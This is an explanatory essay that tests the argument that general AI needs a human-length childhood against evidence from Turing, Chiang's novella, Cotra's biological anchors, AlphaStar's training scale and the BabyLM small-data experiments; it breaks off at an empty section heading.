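# How arguments from human developmental timescales fared against actual AI progress

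## The argument from childhood and its premises

The argument from childhood is about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) could do what a capable adult does. People need many years of learning, with constant help from others, before anyone would trust them to run a household or a business alone. Sceptics of near-term general AI infer that a machine would need something comparable. Parts of the argument go back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed around 1950 that engineers build a machine like a child and give it something like a school education.

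The argument concerns general agency, the ability to pursue goals competently in unfamiliar situations over long periods. For example, an employee sent to open a branch in a town she has never visited has to find premises, hire staff, get a permit, and start again when the landlord backs out in the fourth month. A chess program can do none of this, though it may beat her at chess.

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

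1. Human beings are the only general agents anyone knows of.
2. A human being needs roughly 18 to 30 years to become one.
3. Those years go into learning, and much less time would not be enough.
4. The learning depends on other people, who look after the child, correct it and teach it.
5. A machine that is to become a general agent faces the same requirement.
6. So general AI will be slow to arrive, or slow to train.

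The range in step 2 depends on which kind of adult one considers. Dobrev (2013), in *Comparison between the two definitions of AI*, treats the first eighteen years of human life as a training period and holds that one can judge a learner only after training ends. Someone considering a surgeon or a research scientist would put the end of training nearer thirty. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about what happens during childhood, and they are disputable because children also spend those years growing. Step 5 extends the argument to machines and needs separate support, because the first four steps concern only humans.

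The "or" in step 6 also matters, because it joins two different claims. If general AI is slow to train, the first competent machine will take decades to educate, even with the right design. The claim that general AI is slow to arrive is stronger, and it follows most easily if designers have to work by trial and error. Trying ten designs one after another, at twenty years each, would take two centuries. Trying all ten at once would save most of that time, but then nobody could learn from one attempt before starting the next.

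### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, proposed the test now named after him, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Near the end of the paper, he asked how to build a machine that does well at the test, and first estimated the work needed to program it by hand. He said he would be surprised if the program needed more than a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if none of their work had to be discarded.

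Turing wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that this would make it easy to program. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

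That assumption is an early form of step 5, and Turing gave no argument for it. In his earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he had already used the human brain as his guide, on the ground that human intelligence realises its potential only with suitable education. But he drew nearly the opposite conclusion to the one sceptics draw now, because he saw schooling as a shortcut. Sixty people working for fifty years would do 3,000 years of work, far more than a childhood's worth of teaching would take. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c.1951), he suggested that education would in practice be essential for getting a reasonably intelligent machine reasonably soon.

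His estimate was also of the amount of work rather than calendar time. He noted that the machine parts most like nerve cells already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He treated this speed as a margin of safety and never used it to calculate how long the schooling would last.

Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He thought evolution works in much the same way, but that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a remedy and so should improve the machine faster. He also didn't think the machine needed legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, as proof that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other.

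He had even run a small experiment in which he used rewards and punishments to teach a simple machine a few things, though he thought the teaching method too unorthodox for it to count as a real success. He also thought that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments could take in no more information than the number of them applied. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take a great many blows before finding it. The teacher therefore needs another way to pass on instructions and facts, such as a language.

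Researchers still start from this proposal. According to *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024), developmental robotics, which models robot learning on how children learn, took up Turing's suggestion at the start of this century. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) opens with Turing's question and adds a finding from psychology that children seem to build and revise theories of how the world works long before they have mature language. *Formal Raising* (2026) draws a looser lesson from Turing, that intelligence can result from structured development, and rejects the idea that modern AI should imitate children literally.

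### Twenty years in a novella

The best-known wording of the argument comes from fiction. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people raise "digients", software creatures that live in a virtual world and learn from their owners. Ana Alvarado, a former zoo worker, has spent years raising one called Jax. He and his companions are now something like teenagers who can do homework and build gadgets and games, but they have no obvious way to earn a living, and the virtual world they run on is going out of date.

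Ana seeks funding from Exponential Appliances, a robot maker whose research staff hope to create superhuman AI. Brauer, one of the staff, once owned a copy of Jax but gave up after a year because getting useful work out of him would have taken too long. He asks Ana how many generations it will take before she raises a Turing. Ana, though far from sure of this herself, replies that a large enough population of digients could one day raise its own young at "hothouse speeds", without people slowing it down.

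As the pitch fails, she thinks to herself that the common sense a person gets from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible".

Mathematicians call a string of digits algorithmically incompressible when no program shorter than the string will print it. Read literally, Ana's claim is that no summary of twenty years' experience is much shorter than the experience. This concerns how much material a learner needs, not how fast the learner could get through it, since a computer reads an incompressible file as quickly as any other file of the same size. Ana doesn't separate the two questions, and thinks a machine needs all of the experience and also all of the years.

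She then concedes that once a digient has lived through its twenty years, anyone can copy the result without limit. She objects to the copies on moral grounds, since each would have lived a life and would deserve some respect. So even on her view, only the first machine has to go through the childhood.

Chiang invented the digients and decided how fast they would learn, so his character's thought is not evidence about machines. People still cite the passage as an argument. The philosopher Catherine Stinson quotes it in *Raising an AI Teenager* to support the view that general AI would need physical and social experience of the real world. *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Alison Gopnik each brought up Chiang when looking for a framework to discuss AI. Chiang told Crockett that he was surprised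 to hear it.

Chiang himself holds a version of the argument. In an interview with Boing Boing (2010), he complained that science fiction usually assumes two miracles: that someone builds software as capable as a human brain, and that someone then makes it as useful as a butler, with no account of how. He said a machine equal to a newborn baby would be only halfway there, because it takes years to turn a human being into a useful employee, and longer the more useful the employee is to be. He allowed that once one machine had been trained, copying it might avoid the need to train others. Chiang told James Yeh, in *An Interview with Ted Chiang*, that he had wanted to contrast the time it takes to raise a person with the speed at which software becomes obsolete, and in the novella the platform becomes defunct before the pupil grows up.

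He has also estimated the labour involved, telling Gopnik that making a person takes "several hundred thousand hours of effort", as quoted in *Raising Artificial Intelligences Like Children*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog. Twenty years contain only about 175,000 hours, so he must be adding up the efforts of several people. His figure is still far lower than that for Turing's alternative, 3,000 years of programming by hand, which comes to six million hours at 2,000 working hours a year.

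### How a language model is made and used

People now measure the argument mostly against language models, which nobody raises the way Ana raised Jax. A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into a prediction. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word.

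Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage. The network receives a passage from a web page, a book or computer code, and predicts the next token. A training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights very slightly to make that token more likely. It does this over trillions of tokens. Whatever the model learns about grammar, chemistry or people's motives, it learns without anyone explaining it, because it helps predict text.

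The result is good at continuing documents but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes a learner that takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. This can go wrong in familiar ways. Christian tells of a girl who, after her father praised her for sweeping up crumbs, tipped them back onto the floor to sweep them up again.

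The rewards can come from people. In a 2017 experiment by DeepMind and OpenAI, a person compared pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and picked whichever looked closer to a backflip. After the person had made a few hundred choices over about an hour, the robot could do backflips. Developers later applied the method to text, paying workers to choose the better of two answers. Rewards can also come from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether the model's code works.

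Developers normally leave a model's weights fixed after training. Huge numbers of people then use the same network, and their conversations don't change it. The model can still learn from the text within a session, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user explains that in her office a "blue form" means a refund of more than a hundred pounds, the model will use the term correctly for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation, someone has to explain the term again.

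An AI agent, in the current commercial sense, is a model that runs in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to search the web or edit a file. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next action. An agent can work this way for hours and keep notes in files for later sessions, without any change to its weights.

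### Five arguments in one

Step 5 is ambiguous because "the same requirement" could mean at least five things, and a different measurement is relevant to each.

| Premise | What a machine would need | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Decades of training | How long training takes from start to finish |
| Quantity of data | A childhood's worth of experience, or far more | How much data children and machines use to reach the same skill |
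| Practice on long tasks | Many rounds of practice at tasks that last months or years | Whether systems that practise mainly on short tasks can finish long ones |
| Lasting learning on the job | Learning that builds up after the main training | Whether a system keeps getting better at one job over weeks and months |
| Social upbringing | People who care for it, correct it and teach it | How much human help training uses, of what kind, and what happens without it |

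Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, regardless of how much calendar time that takes. If a child can recognise zebras after three pictures and a program needs 3,000, the child is a thousand times more sample-efficient. The program may still learn in far less time, because it can process pictures much faster.

Counting a child's data is hard because of prior knowledge, which is what a learner knows or assumes before it meets a task. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a nearly blank notebook at birth. If evolution has already filled many of the pages, then eighteen years is only the last part of a much longer training, and a machine that starts from nothing has more to learn. But a language model gets a written record of what millions of people have seen and worked out, in a quantity no child could read. Much of the disagreement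 between Ana's side and its critics is about whether reading that record can replace living through the experience.

The premise about long tasks draws on Turing's point about rewards. In pretraining, a model receives a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may work for hours and receive a single score at the end. If a task takes a year and produces one score, a thousand rounds of practice amount to a thousand years of experience, even if a developer runs them in parallel. But skill at short tasks may carry over to long ones, in which case the thousand rounds would be unnecessary.

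The premise about lasting learning concerns adults. An employee in her sixth month knows things about the firm that no manual contains, and she learned them after her education was over. A machine could finish its training in a week and still lack this ability. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes remarks from 1951 in which Turing expected that an elaborate machine that could not learn from experience would be found out because it would repeat the same sort of mistake, unable to correct itself or be corrected by others. This is a concern for language models because their weights are fixed. In-context learning and written notes are the obvious substitutes, and researchers can measure how well they make up for it.

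Chiang insists most on the premise of social upbringing. In an interview excerpted in Adelaide Fan Review's *Chiang* (2023), he called it a real mistake to think that teaching a child is only a matter of adjusting the weights in a network. This premise can also tie a machine's development to human timescales again. Ana's digients run in real time because they need human company and might go feral without it, and a faster computer doesn't make a human teacher talk any faster. But the delay depends largely on the kind of help a machine needs. A thousand paid workers can judge one model's answers in an afternoon, whereas adding more adults doesn't shorten the years a child needs with the same few.

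## Why childhood takes years and machine training takes months

Children learn while their bodies grow, so the length of childhood doesn't show how much of that time learning needs. If childhood takes twenty years because there is so much to learn, a machine with as much to learn might need a comparable amount of experience. But if it takes that long because bodies grow slowly, its length implies nothing about machines.

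Humans mature slowly even for apes, and researchers disagree about why. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, whereas children in foraging societies can't support themselves until at least fifteen (Gopnik 2020, *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*).

### Learning or growing

One group of anthropologists thinks childhood is long because human skills are hard to learn. Their embodied capital theory starts from the fact that people live largely on foods that are nourishing but hard to get, such as large game and deeply buried tubers. Becoming good at getting them takes years, during which parents feed their children. This is worthwhile because a skilled adult produces far more food than one person eats.

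Gopnik also explains childhood's length by learning, but she emphasizes exploration. Someone choosing a restaurant can go to a reliable one for a good meal or try an unknown one to find out what it's like. It makes sense to try new places early, while there is still time to use what one learns. Computer scientists use the same idea in simulated annealing, where a search program starts with large random jumps between possible solutions and gradually makes them smaller, so that it doesn't settle for the first decent one. Gopnik thinks childhood is the period of large jumps, which is possible because adults feed and protect children. If she is right, children should sometimes search more widely than adults do, and she cites experiments in which they did.

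Embodied capital theory predicts that children will take longer to master foods that are harder to get, and this holds up fairly well. Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022), in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, pooled records on 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. Ten-year-olds brought in about half as much as twenty-year-olds. Children became good at collecting fruit early, while their returns from tubers and game kept rising into adulthood. Hunting takes longest to master, with skill peaking in the early thirties across about 23,000 hunting records from 40 locations, according to *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*.

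If the theory is right, a child who knows more should also bring home more than an equally big and strong child who knows less. The evidence for that is weaker. Pretelli and colleagues couldn't separate knowledge from size, because children gain both as they get older. They also cite a study of the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, in which children who had spent time away at boarding school did no worse than others at collecting food. In *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania*, Pretelli, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2023) measured height, grip strength and knowledge of local wildlife separately, and observed 370 foraging trips. They detected no effect of a forager's own knowledge on the catch, possibly because the children forage in groups and tell each other where to look.

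The growth explanation is that a child stays small because the brain is using energy that the rest of the body would need to grow. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa et al., 2014) uses existing brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain consumes from birth to adulthood. Consumption peaks in childhood, at 66% of what the whole body uses at rest, and the body grows most slowly at about the same age. If the explanation is right, growth should speed up again as the brain's demand falls, and on average it does.

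Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022), in *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, looked for the same trade-off using blood flow to the brain as a stand-in for energy use. In 42 children, blood flow peaked at about 5.6 years, close to the 5.2 years that Kuzawa's group had found for glucose. But once the researchers allowed for age, children with higher blood flow were no leaner than other children. So far, the trade-off appears in averages across ages but not in differences between children of the same age, though 42 is a small sample.

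Kuzawa treats growth and learning as compatible explanations for long childhood. In Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), he linked the peak in the brain's energy use to synapses, the connections between brain cells, which are most numerous at the age when children learn many of the things they will need. That peak comes at about five, though, years before children can do adult work. The brain's energy needs can explain why small children grow slowly, but not why hunters keep improving until their thirties.

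Brain cells also appear to mature on their own schedule. Neurons of the human cortex take months to years to start working like adult ones. *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* reports that they keep this slow pace even when grown in a dish or transplanted into a mouse's brain. In that study, briefly blocking certain proteins in the cells that give rise to neurons made the neurons mature sooner. So part of the delay comes from chemistry inside the cell, and better teaching wouldn't shorten that part.

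Nobody has worked out how much of childhood each explanation accounts for. The answer does not matter much for the calendar premise, because a computer has no body to grow and no neurons to wait for. It may still have a great deal to learn, but a childhood's worth of experience takes twenty years only for a learner that has a single body and experiences the world in real time.

### How a machine gets years of practice in weeks

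A program that practises in a simulated world can do so as fast as its hardware allows. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, notes that researchers can often choose how many times per second a network runs, so its speed isn't fixed the way a person's is. Hardware also keeps improving. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled, partly because the newer chips were more powerful.

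Developers can also run many copies of a network at once. Each copy practises separately, a training program uses the results from all of them to adjust one set of weights, and every copy then continues with the updated weights. Children can't combine their learning this way. A girl who learns Spanish during a year in Peru can tell her brother about the trip, but he still has to learn Spanish himself.

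The standard example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, a war game in which two players build up economies and armies in real time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the version that beat Grzegorz Komincz, one of the world's strongest professionals, by five games to nil. DeepMind trained a league of agents against one another for 14 days, and each agent played for the equivalent of up to 200 years. Oriol Vinyals, one of the lead researchers, later explained that 200 years came to about 10 million games.

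The thousands of years that people often quote belong to a later version, which trained for 44 days and reached a higher rating than 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give no total in years, and the totals in circulation differ widely, but their other figures are enough to work one out. The training program for each agent processed about 50,000 steps of play per second and used every step twice, so it took in about 25,000 new steps per second. A step covered 0.37 seconds of the game on average. That gives:

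25,000 × 0.37 seconds ≈ 9,250 seconds of play per second of training

9,250 × 44 days ≈ 407,000 days ≈ 1,100 years per agent

The league had 12 agents in training at any time, so together they went through roughly 13,000 years.

The whole gain came from each agent practising in 16,000 matches at once, and from the copies playing those matches picking up the latest weights every ten seconds. At 25,000 steps per second across all the matches, each match advanced about 1.6 steps, or 0.6 seconds of game time, every second. On these figures, a single match ran more slowly than it would between two people.

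AlphaStar needed far more practice than any human professional has had, so it was less sample-efficient, but it took less calendar time. Before it played any practice matches, it learned to imitate moves from 971,000 recorded human games, and imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. A match lasts only about ten minutes, so each agent could see how a strategy turned out and try another one many times a day. If a match lasted a year, none of the 16,000 running in parallel at normal speed would have finished in 44 days.

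The finished agent ran on a single consumer graphics card, and DeepMind could have installed it on any number of machines. Only the first copy needed training, as with the digients in Chiang's novella.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra's report is the best-known attempt to use human childhood in a quantitative AI forecast. It estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra made six estimates of the computation required, each based on a biological fact. One, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood.

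The starting point is a brain that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. That figure comes from a report by Joe Carlsmith and is very uncertain. Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, so:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra put the cost of that much computation at about $10 million in 2019. The thirty years are "subjective", so a simulated brain running at ten times normal speed would get through them in three.

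She then multiplied the result by a penalty, because she assumed engineers would be less efficient than nature. Her median penalty was 1,000, which raised the requirement to 10²⁷ operations. One reason for the penalty was that many models already needed far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. Another was a comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the human products typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make.

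Even with the penalty, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She put the most weight on estimates drawn from how neural networks behave, which had medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations. (The forecast as a whole centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late.)

She gave the anchor low weight for two main reasons. First, it conflicted with her beliefs about neural networks. So little computation would be enough only if a network could run on about 10¹¹ or 10¹² operations per second and learn from problems with a very short horizon length, where it got a useful training signal every few seconds. She doubted both, and her central estimate for a transformative model was 10¹⁶ operations per second. Second, the anchor made transformative AI suspiciously cheap. AlphaStar had already used about 10²³ operations, and several companies could have paid for a hundred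 or a thousand times as much, so if that much computation were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already.

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, thinks the anchor should get more weight. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's neural networks and hasn't been discovered yet. On that assumption, we can't use measurements of neural networks to estimate how much computation the algorithm needs. It is also unsurprising that no company has trained such a system, since none has the algorithm.

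Both replies work if one grants the assumption. But Cotra had more or less ruled it out, as Byrnes acknowledges, because she was forecasting what people could do with methods similar to existing ones. So she and Byrnes disagree mostly about whether general AI will come from neural networks or from something closer to the brain.

Byrnes has a better argument against the penalty. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is already a count of computer operations. On the hardware Byrnes had in mind, performing that many per second would take about 200 kilowatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. The machine is therefore 10,000 times less efficient even without the penalty, and a further factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. He suspects that the true factor is well below one, because engineers who understand what a circuit does don't need to simulate its cells. Thirty neurons that pass a wave of activity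 around in a loop might be replaced by one line of code that computes a sine wave. This is reasonable for circuits that people understand, but they don't currently understand most of the brain.

Byrnes uses AlphaStar to estimate how long the training would take. If 10²³ operations took 14 days, then 10²⁴ would take 140 days. A thirty-year upbringing would therefore take less than five months, with the system running about 80 times faster than real time. However, the 14 days are from the first version of AlphaStar. If the 10²³ operations belong to the later version, which trained for 44 days, the same calculation gives 440 days, which is still a small fraction of thirty years.

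A larger weakness of the comparison is that AlphaStar's practice split easily into thousands of separate matches, while a childhood has to happen in order because later learning builds on earlier learning. To speed up a single childhood, engineers would have to divide one brain among many chips, which would then spend much of their time exchanging signals. Byrnes discusses a 2015 estimate by the research group AI Impacts which implied that supercomputers of the time couldn't quite run a brain at normal speed. At that rate, training would take decades. He answers that most connections in the brain are short. If each of 400 chips handled a cube of brain a little over a centimetre across, most signals would never leave their chip, and by his calculation the traffic between chips would fall about a thousandfold. He says he is no expert on this and claims only that it's plausible that waiting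 for training runs would add less than five years, where "plausible" means a chance of more than 25%.

He also expects developers to need very few full-length runs, perhaps one or two. He believes OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 at full size only once, after choosing the settings from smaller experiments. If the same approach works for a brain-like system, developers wouldn't have to run one childhood-length experiment after another, and the claim that general AI will be slow to arrive would lose much of its support.

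Developers have since gone far beyond the lifetime anchor's starting figure. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020 and that training computation has grown 3.6 times a year since. At that rate, the largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations in about 2022 and reached roughly 2 × 10²⁶ in 2026, as much as 200 human childhoods on Carlsmith's estimate. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same as his figure for a brain. A developer running 100,000 of them at 40% of their top speed would finish 2 × 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Keeping that many chips busy takes a lot of engineering, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* stresses, but that work is a routine part of the business.

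The anchor fails by those numbers. If a brain's lifetime of computation were enough to turn a neural network into a general agent, the models of 2022 should have been general agents, and they weren't close. The version with the penalty does a little better. Developers haven't reached 10²⁷ raw operations, but Cotra stated her requirement for 2020 methods, and according to the same post, better methods have roughly tripled the effectiveness of each operation every year. By that measure, developers passed the equivalent of 10²⁷ in about 2024, and that year's models still couldn't run a business alone. So Cotra was right to give the anchor little weight for neural networks. Byrnes's version remains untested because nobody has the algorithm it is about.

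### Experience that only the world can supply

Byrnes considers the objection that a machine might become a general agent only by controlling a real robot, handling objects and chatting with people for tens of thousands of hours, one after another. Faster chips wouldn't shorten this training, and twenty thousand hours is more than two years without a break. He thinks this scenario is highly unlikely. He expects videos, books and virtual worlds to supply nearly all the experience, with a little real-world practice at the end, and points out that people who have spent their lives in the real world quickly learn to get around in a virtual one. That comparison is a bit generous, because designers make virtual worlds to suit people's existing habits, an advantage that a machine trained on video wouldn't have in the real world.

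Even real experience can often be gathered in parallel. A thousand robots that each practise picking up cups for an hour get a thousand hours of practice. But running more copies can't remove the wait when one event has to follow another. An employee who opens a branch in a new town finds out in the second winter whether the customers from the first one have come back. A company could open fifty branches and compare them, but it would still have to wait for the second winter.

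Written records can replace some of the waiting if somebody has already been through something similar. A simulation can replace more of it if it is accurate. AlphaStar had a perfect simulation because it practised on the game itself. No simulation is that accurate for a town, or for how a patient will be doing five years after a new operation. A machine that has to learn those things from its own experience will take as long as a person would.

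## How much language children and models need

Language models avoid most of that waiting by learning from written records, but they train on vastly more text than any person reads. The premise about quantity of data is therefore harder to dismiss than the one about calendar time. If people learn from a tiny fraction of the language that models use, they may have a way of learning that machines lack.

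### Counting the words

In a 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. For someone awake fifteen hours a day, that gives:

2,000 words × 15 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 197 million words

Patel's own total is about 200 million tokens. Words are slightly longer than tokens, so 197 million words would be closer to 260 million tokens, but the hourly rate is too rough for the difference to matter.

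Psychologists get similar totals by recording samples of family life and extrapolating. Michael Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) puts the upper end at about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and at least 200 million by age twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week could reach 400 million. Children in homes with little talk hear about 100,000 words a month, or roughly 30 million by age twenty. For early childhood alone, *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 100 million words.

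Models read far more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At 2,000 words an hour, a person would need about two million years to hear that much. Epoch AI lists about 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both from 2025. Taking 10 to 100 trillion tokens as the range for leading models gives:

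10¹³ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 50,000

10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 500,000

Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which would require a training set of about 200 trillion tokens. That ratio is somewhat too high for a typical person and a typical leading model. But children from quiet homes also grow up to be competent adults, and Frank points out that they can learn the rules of a new board game at school like anyone else. If 30 million words are enough for a person, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has used about three million times as much language as a person needs.

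The gap has also grown. Frank estimated it at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 by comparing children with models such as GPT-3, which had trained on about 500 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that language training sets have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year. Growth may be slower among the leading models, since DeepSeek only about doubled its training set between V3, at the end of 2024, and V4.

These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, though, because children and models end up with different skills. A leading model can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no twenty-year-old can do. A fairer test is to give a model as much language as a child gets and see what it learns.

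### Models on a child's allowance

Researchers have run this test every year since 2023 in a competition called BabyLM. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the main class, or 10 million in a smaller one. The organisers supply a collection of transcribed talk with children, children's books, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and adult conversation, but entrants may assemble their own.

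A hundred million words is a generous allowance for a child, and models can also read them several times. In the first two years of the BabyLM Challenge, entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers then set a limit of about ten passes, partly because no child hears the same words dozens or hundreds of times. That still lets a model in the main class process about a billion words.

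The third round drew 32 models. The best new entry in the main class averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, scored when the organisers retrained it as a baseline. GPT-BERT learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in blanks. Changes like this, to the network's design or its prediction task, have generally worked best. Many entrants tried the more childlike approach of training on easy text before harder text, with less success.

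For the fourth round, the organisers' call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), added a class for models that learn several languages. One of the stronger main-class entries came from Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, whose network partly separates what a word means from how it relates to the words around it. Their best model ranked sixth of 55 when they wrote. Its results differ greatly from one kind of test to another:

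| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing | Score of the model by Brasoveanu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair | 50 | 79.5 |
| EWoK | Judge which statement fits a situation | 50 | 59.5 |
| COMPS | Infer that a newly named animal has the properties of its kind | 50 | 59.2 |
| GlobalPIQA | Choose the sensible way to do something physical | 37.5 | 36.2 |
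| Entity tracking | Work out what is in a box after several moves | about 20 | 20.9 |

The model learned a good deal of grammar but hardly any common sense about objects. Its EWoK score was the highest in the class at the time, and it was still only about ten points better than guessing. (The guessing score for entity tracking assumes five possible answers, as in the previous round. The test is also erratic: one training run of a related model scored 34, while two others with the same design scored 21.)

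Scores in the smaller class are improving by fractions of a point. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Qiushi Engine, an AI research system that read the literature, designed models and ran the experiments itself. On 8 September 2026, its best model led the public ranking with an average of 42.25 across nine measures. Its previous model scored 42.02, and the best entry from any other team scored 41.80.

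Some entrants improved the training text instead of the model. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the multilingual class at submission. Joining short scraps of text into passages of about 500 words raised its average score from 39.5 to 45.8. Edman and Fraser then used an existing language model to remove fillers such as "uh" and "you know", which are present in the speech children learn from, and to translate the result from English into Dutch and Chinese. This added another 2.7 points, but that gain depended partly on outside text, because the editing model had trained on far more than the competition allows.

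### How close the small models come

Models need far less than 50,000 times as much language as children to learn grammar. Some third-round models did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama series, which had trained on trillions of tokens. The Llama model evidently used most of those tokens to learn things other than grammar.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared models from nine studies of syntax learning, all trained on 100 million words or fewer. The best model, GPT-BERT, chose the grammatical sentence 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual human raters score roughly 90%, and their majority answer is correct 96% of the time. By about age five, when they have heard around 50 million words, children process syntax much as adults do.

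A model trained on twice as much language as a five-year-old has heard comes within a few points of an adult rater on this test. But the test mostly covers constructions that are common in any collection of text, and linguists are more interested in those that children rarely hear and still get right. For example, to turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front. A learner who had learned the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would say "is the boy who smiling can swim?" Models trained on transcripts of talk with children don't follow the correct rule. On a set of tests built around such cases, a small model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and it did barely better than guessing on the items about forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help.

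Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently reach human level on any syntax benchmark. They add that the comparison already favors the models, since most of them were trained on the same text three to ten times.

In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions and examples, is another difference between children and models. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the small models this way but concluded that robust in-context learning doesn't develop with so little data. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 12 to 25 times what a person hears and reads by eighteen, a much smaller gap than the headline ratio. However, the ability is only beginning to appear at that stage, and the model is still far worse at learning a new task than a schoolchild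 learning a board game.

### Children speed up

Suppose a child can say a word once they have learned enough from hearing it. If every hearing contributes equally, learning depends only on how much the child has heard. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, tested whether each hearing contributes more as children grow.

He used vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in at least three times for each of 1,841 children, who were between 8 and 36 months old and learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to the child's age raised to some power. A power of 1 means that the drops stay the same size. His estimates of the power ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

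By those numbers, children learn very fast. A child who goes from 20 to 22 months has had 10% more time to listen. With a power of 10.6, that raises the odds of saying a particular word by 175%, compared with 10% for a power of 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 24 million words of child-directed speech, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The models' power was close to 1. Because this training repeated the same text several times, he also trained separate models on samples from half a million words to the full 24 million, and again found no acceleration.

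Children's memory and processing speed improve over these years, which may explain part of the acceleration. Children also use words they already know to work out new ones. Frank's data can't separate these causes. The checklists also record what children say, which depends on their ability to speak as well as on what they understand. Models may also accelerate, but later. A leading model can use a new word correctly after one explanation in its input, which GPT-2 trained on a toddler's share of language can't do. If models do accelerate later, children reach the efficient stage after millions of words and models only after billions.

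### Learning from one child's recordings

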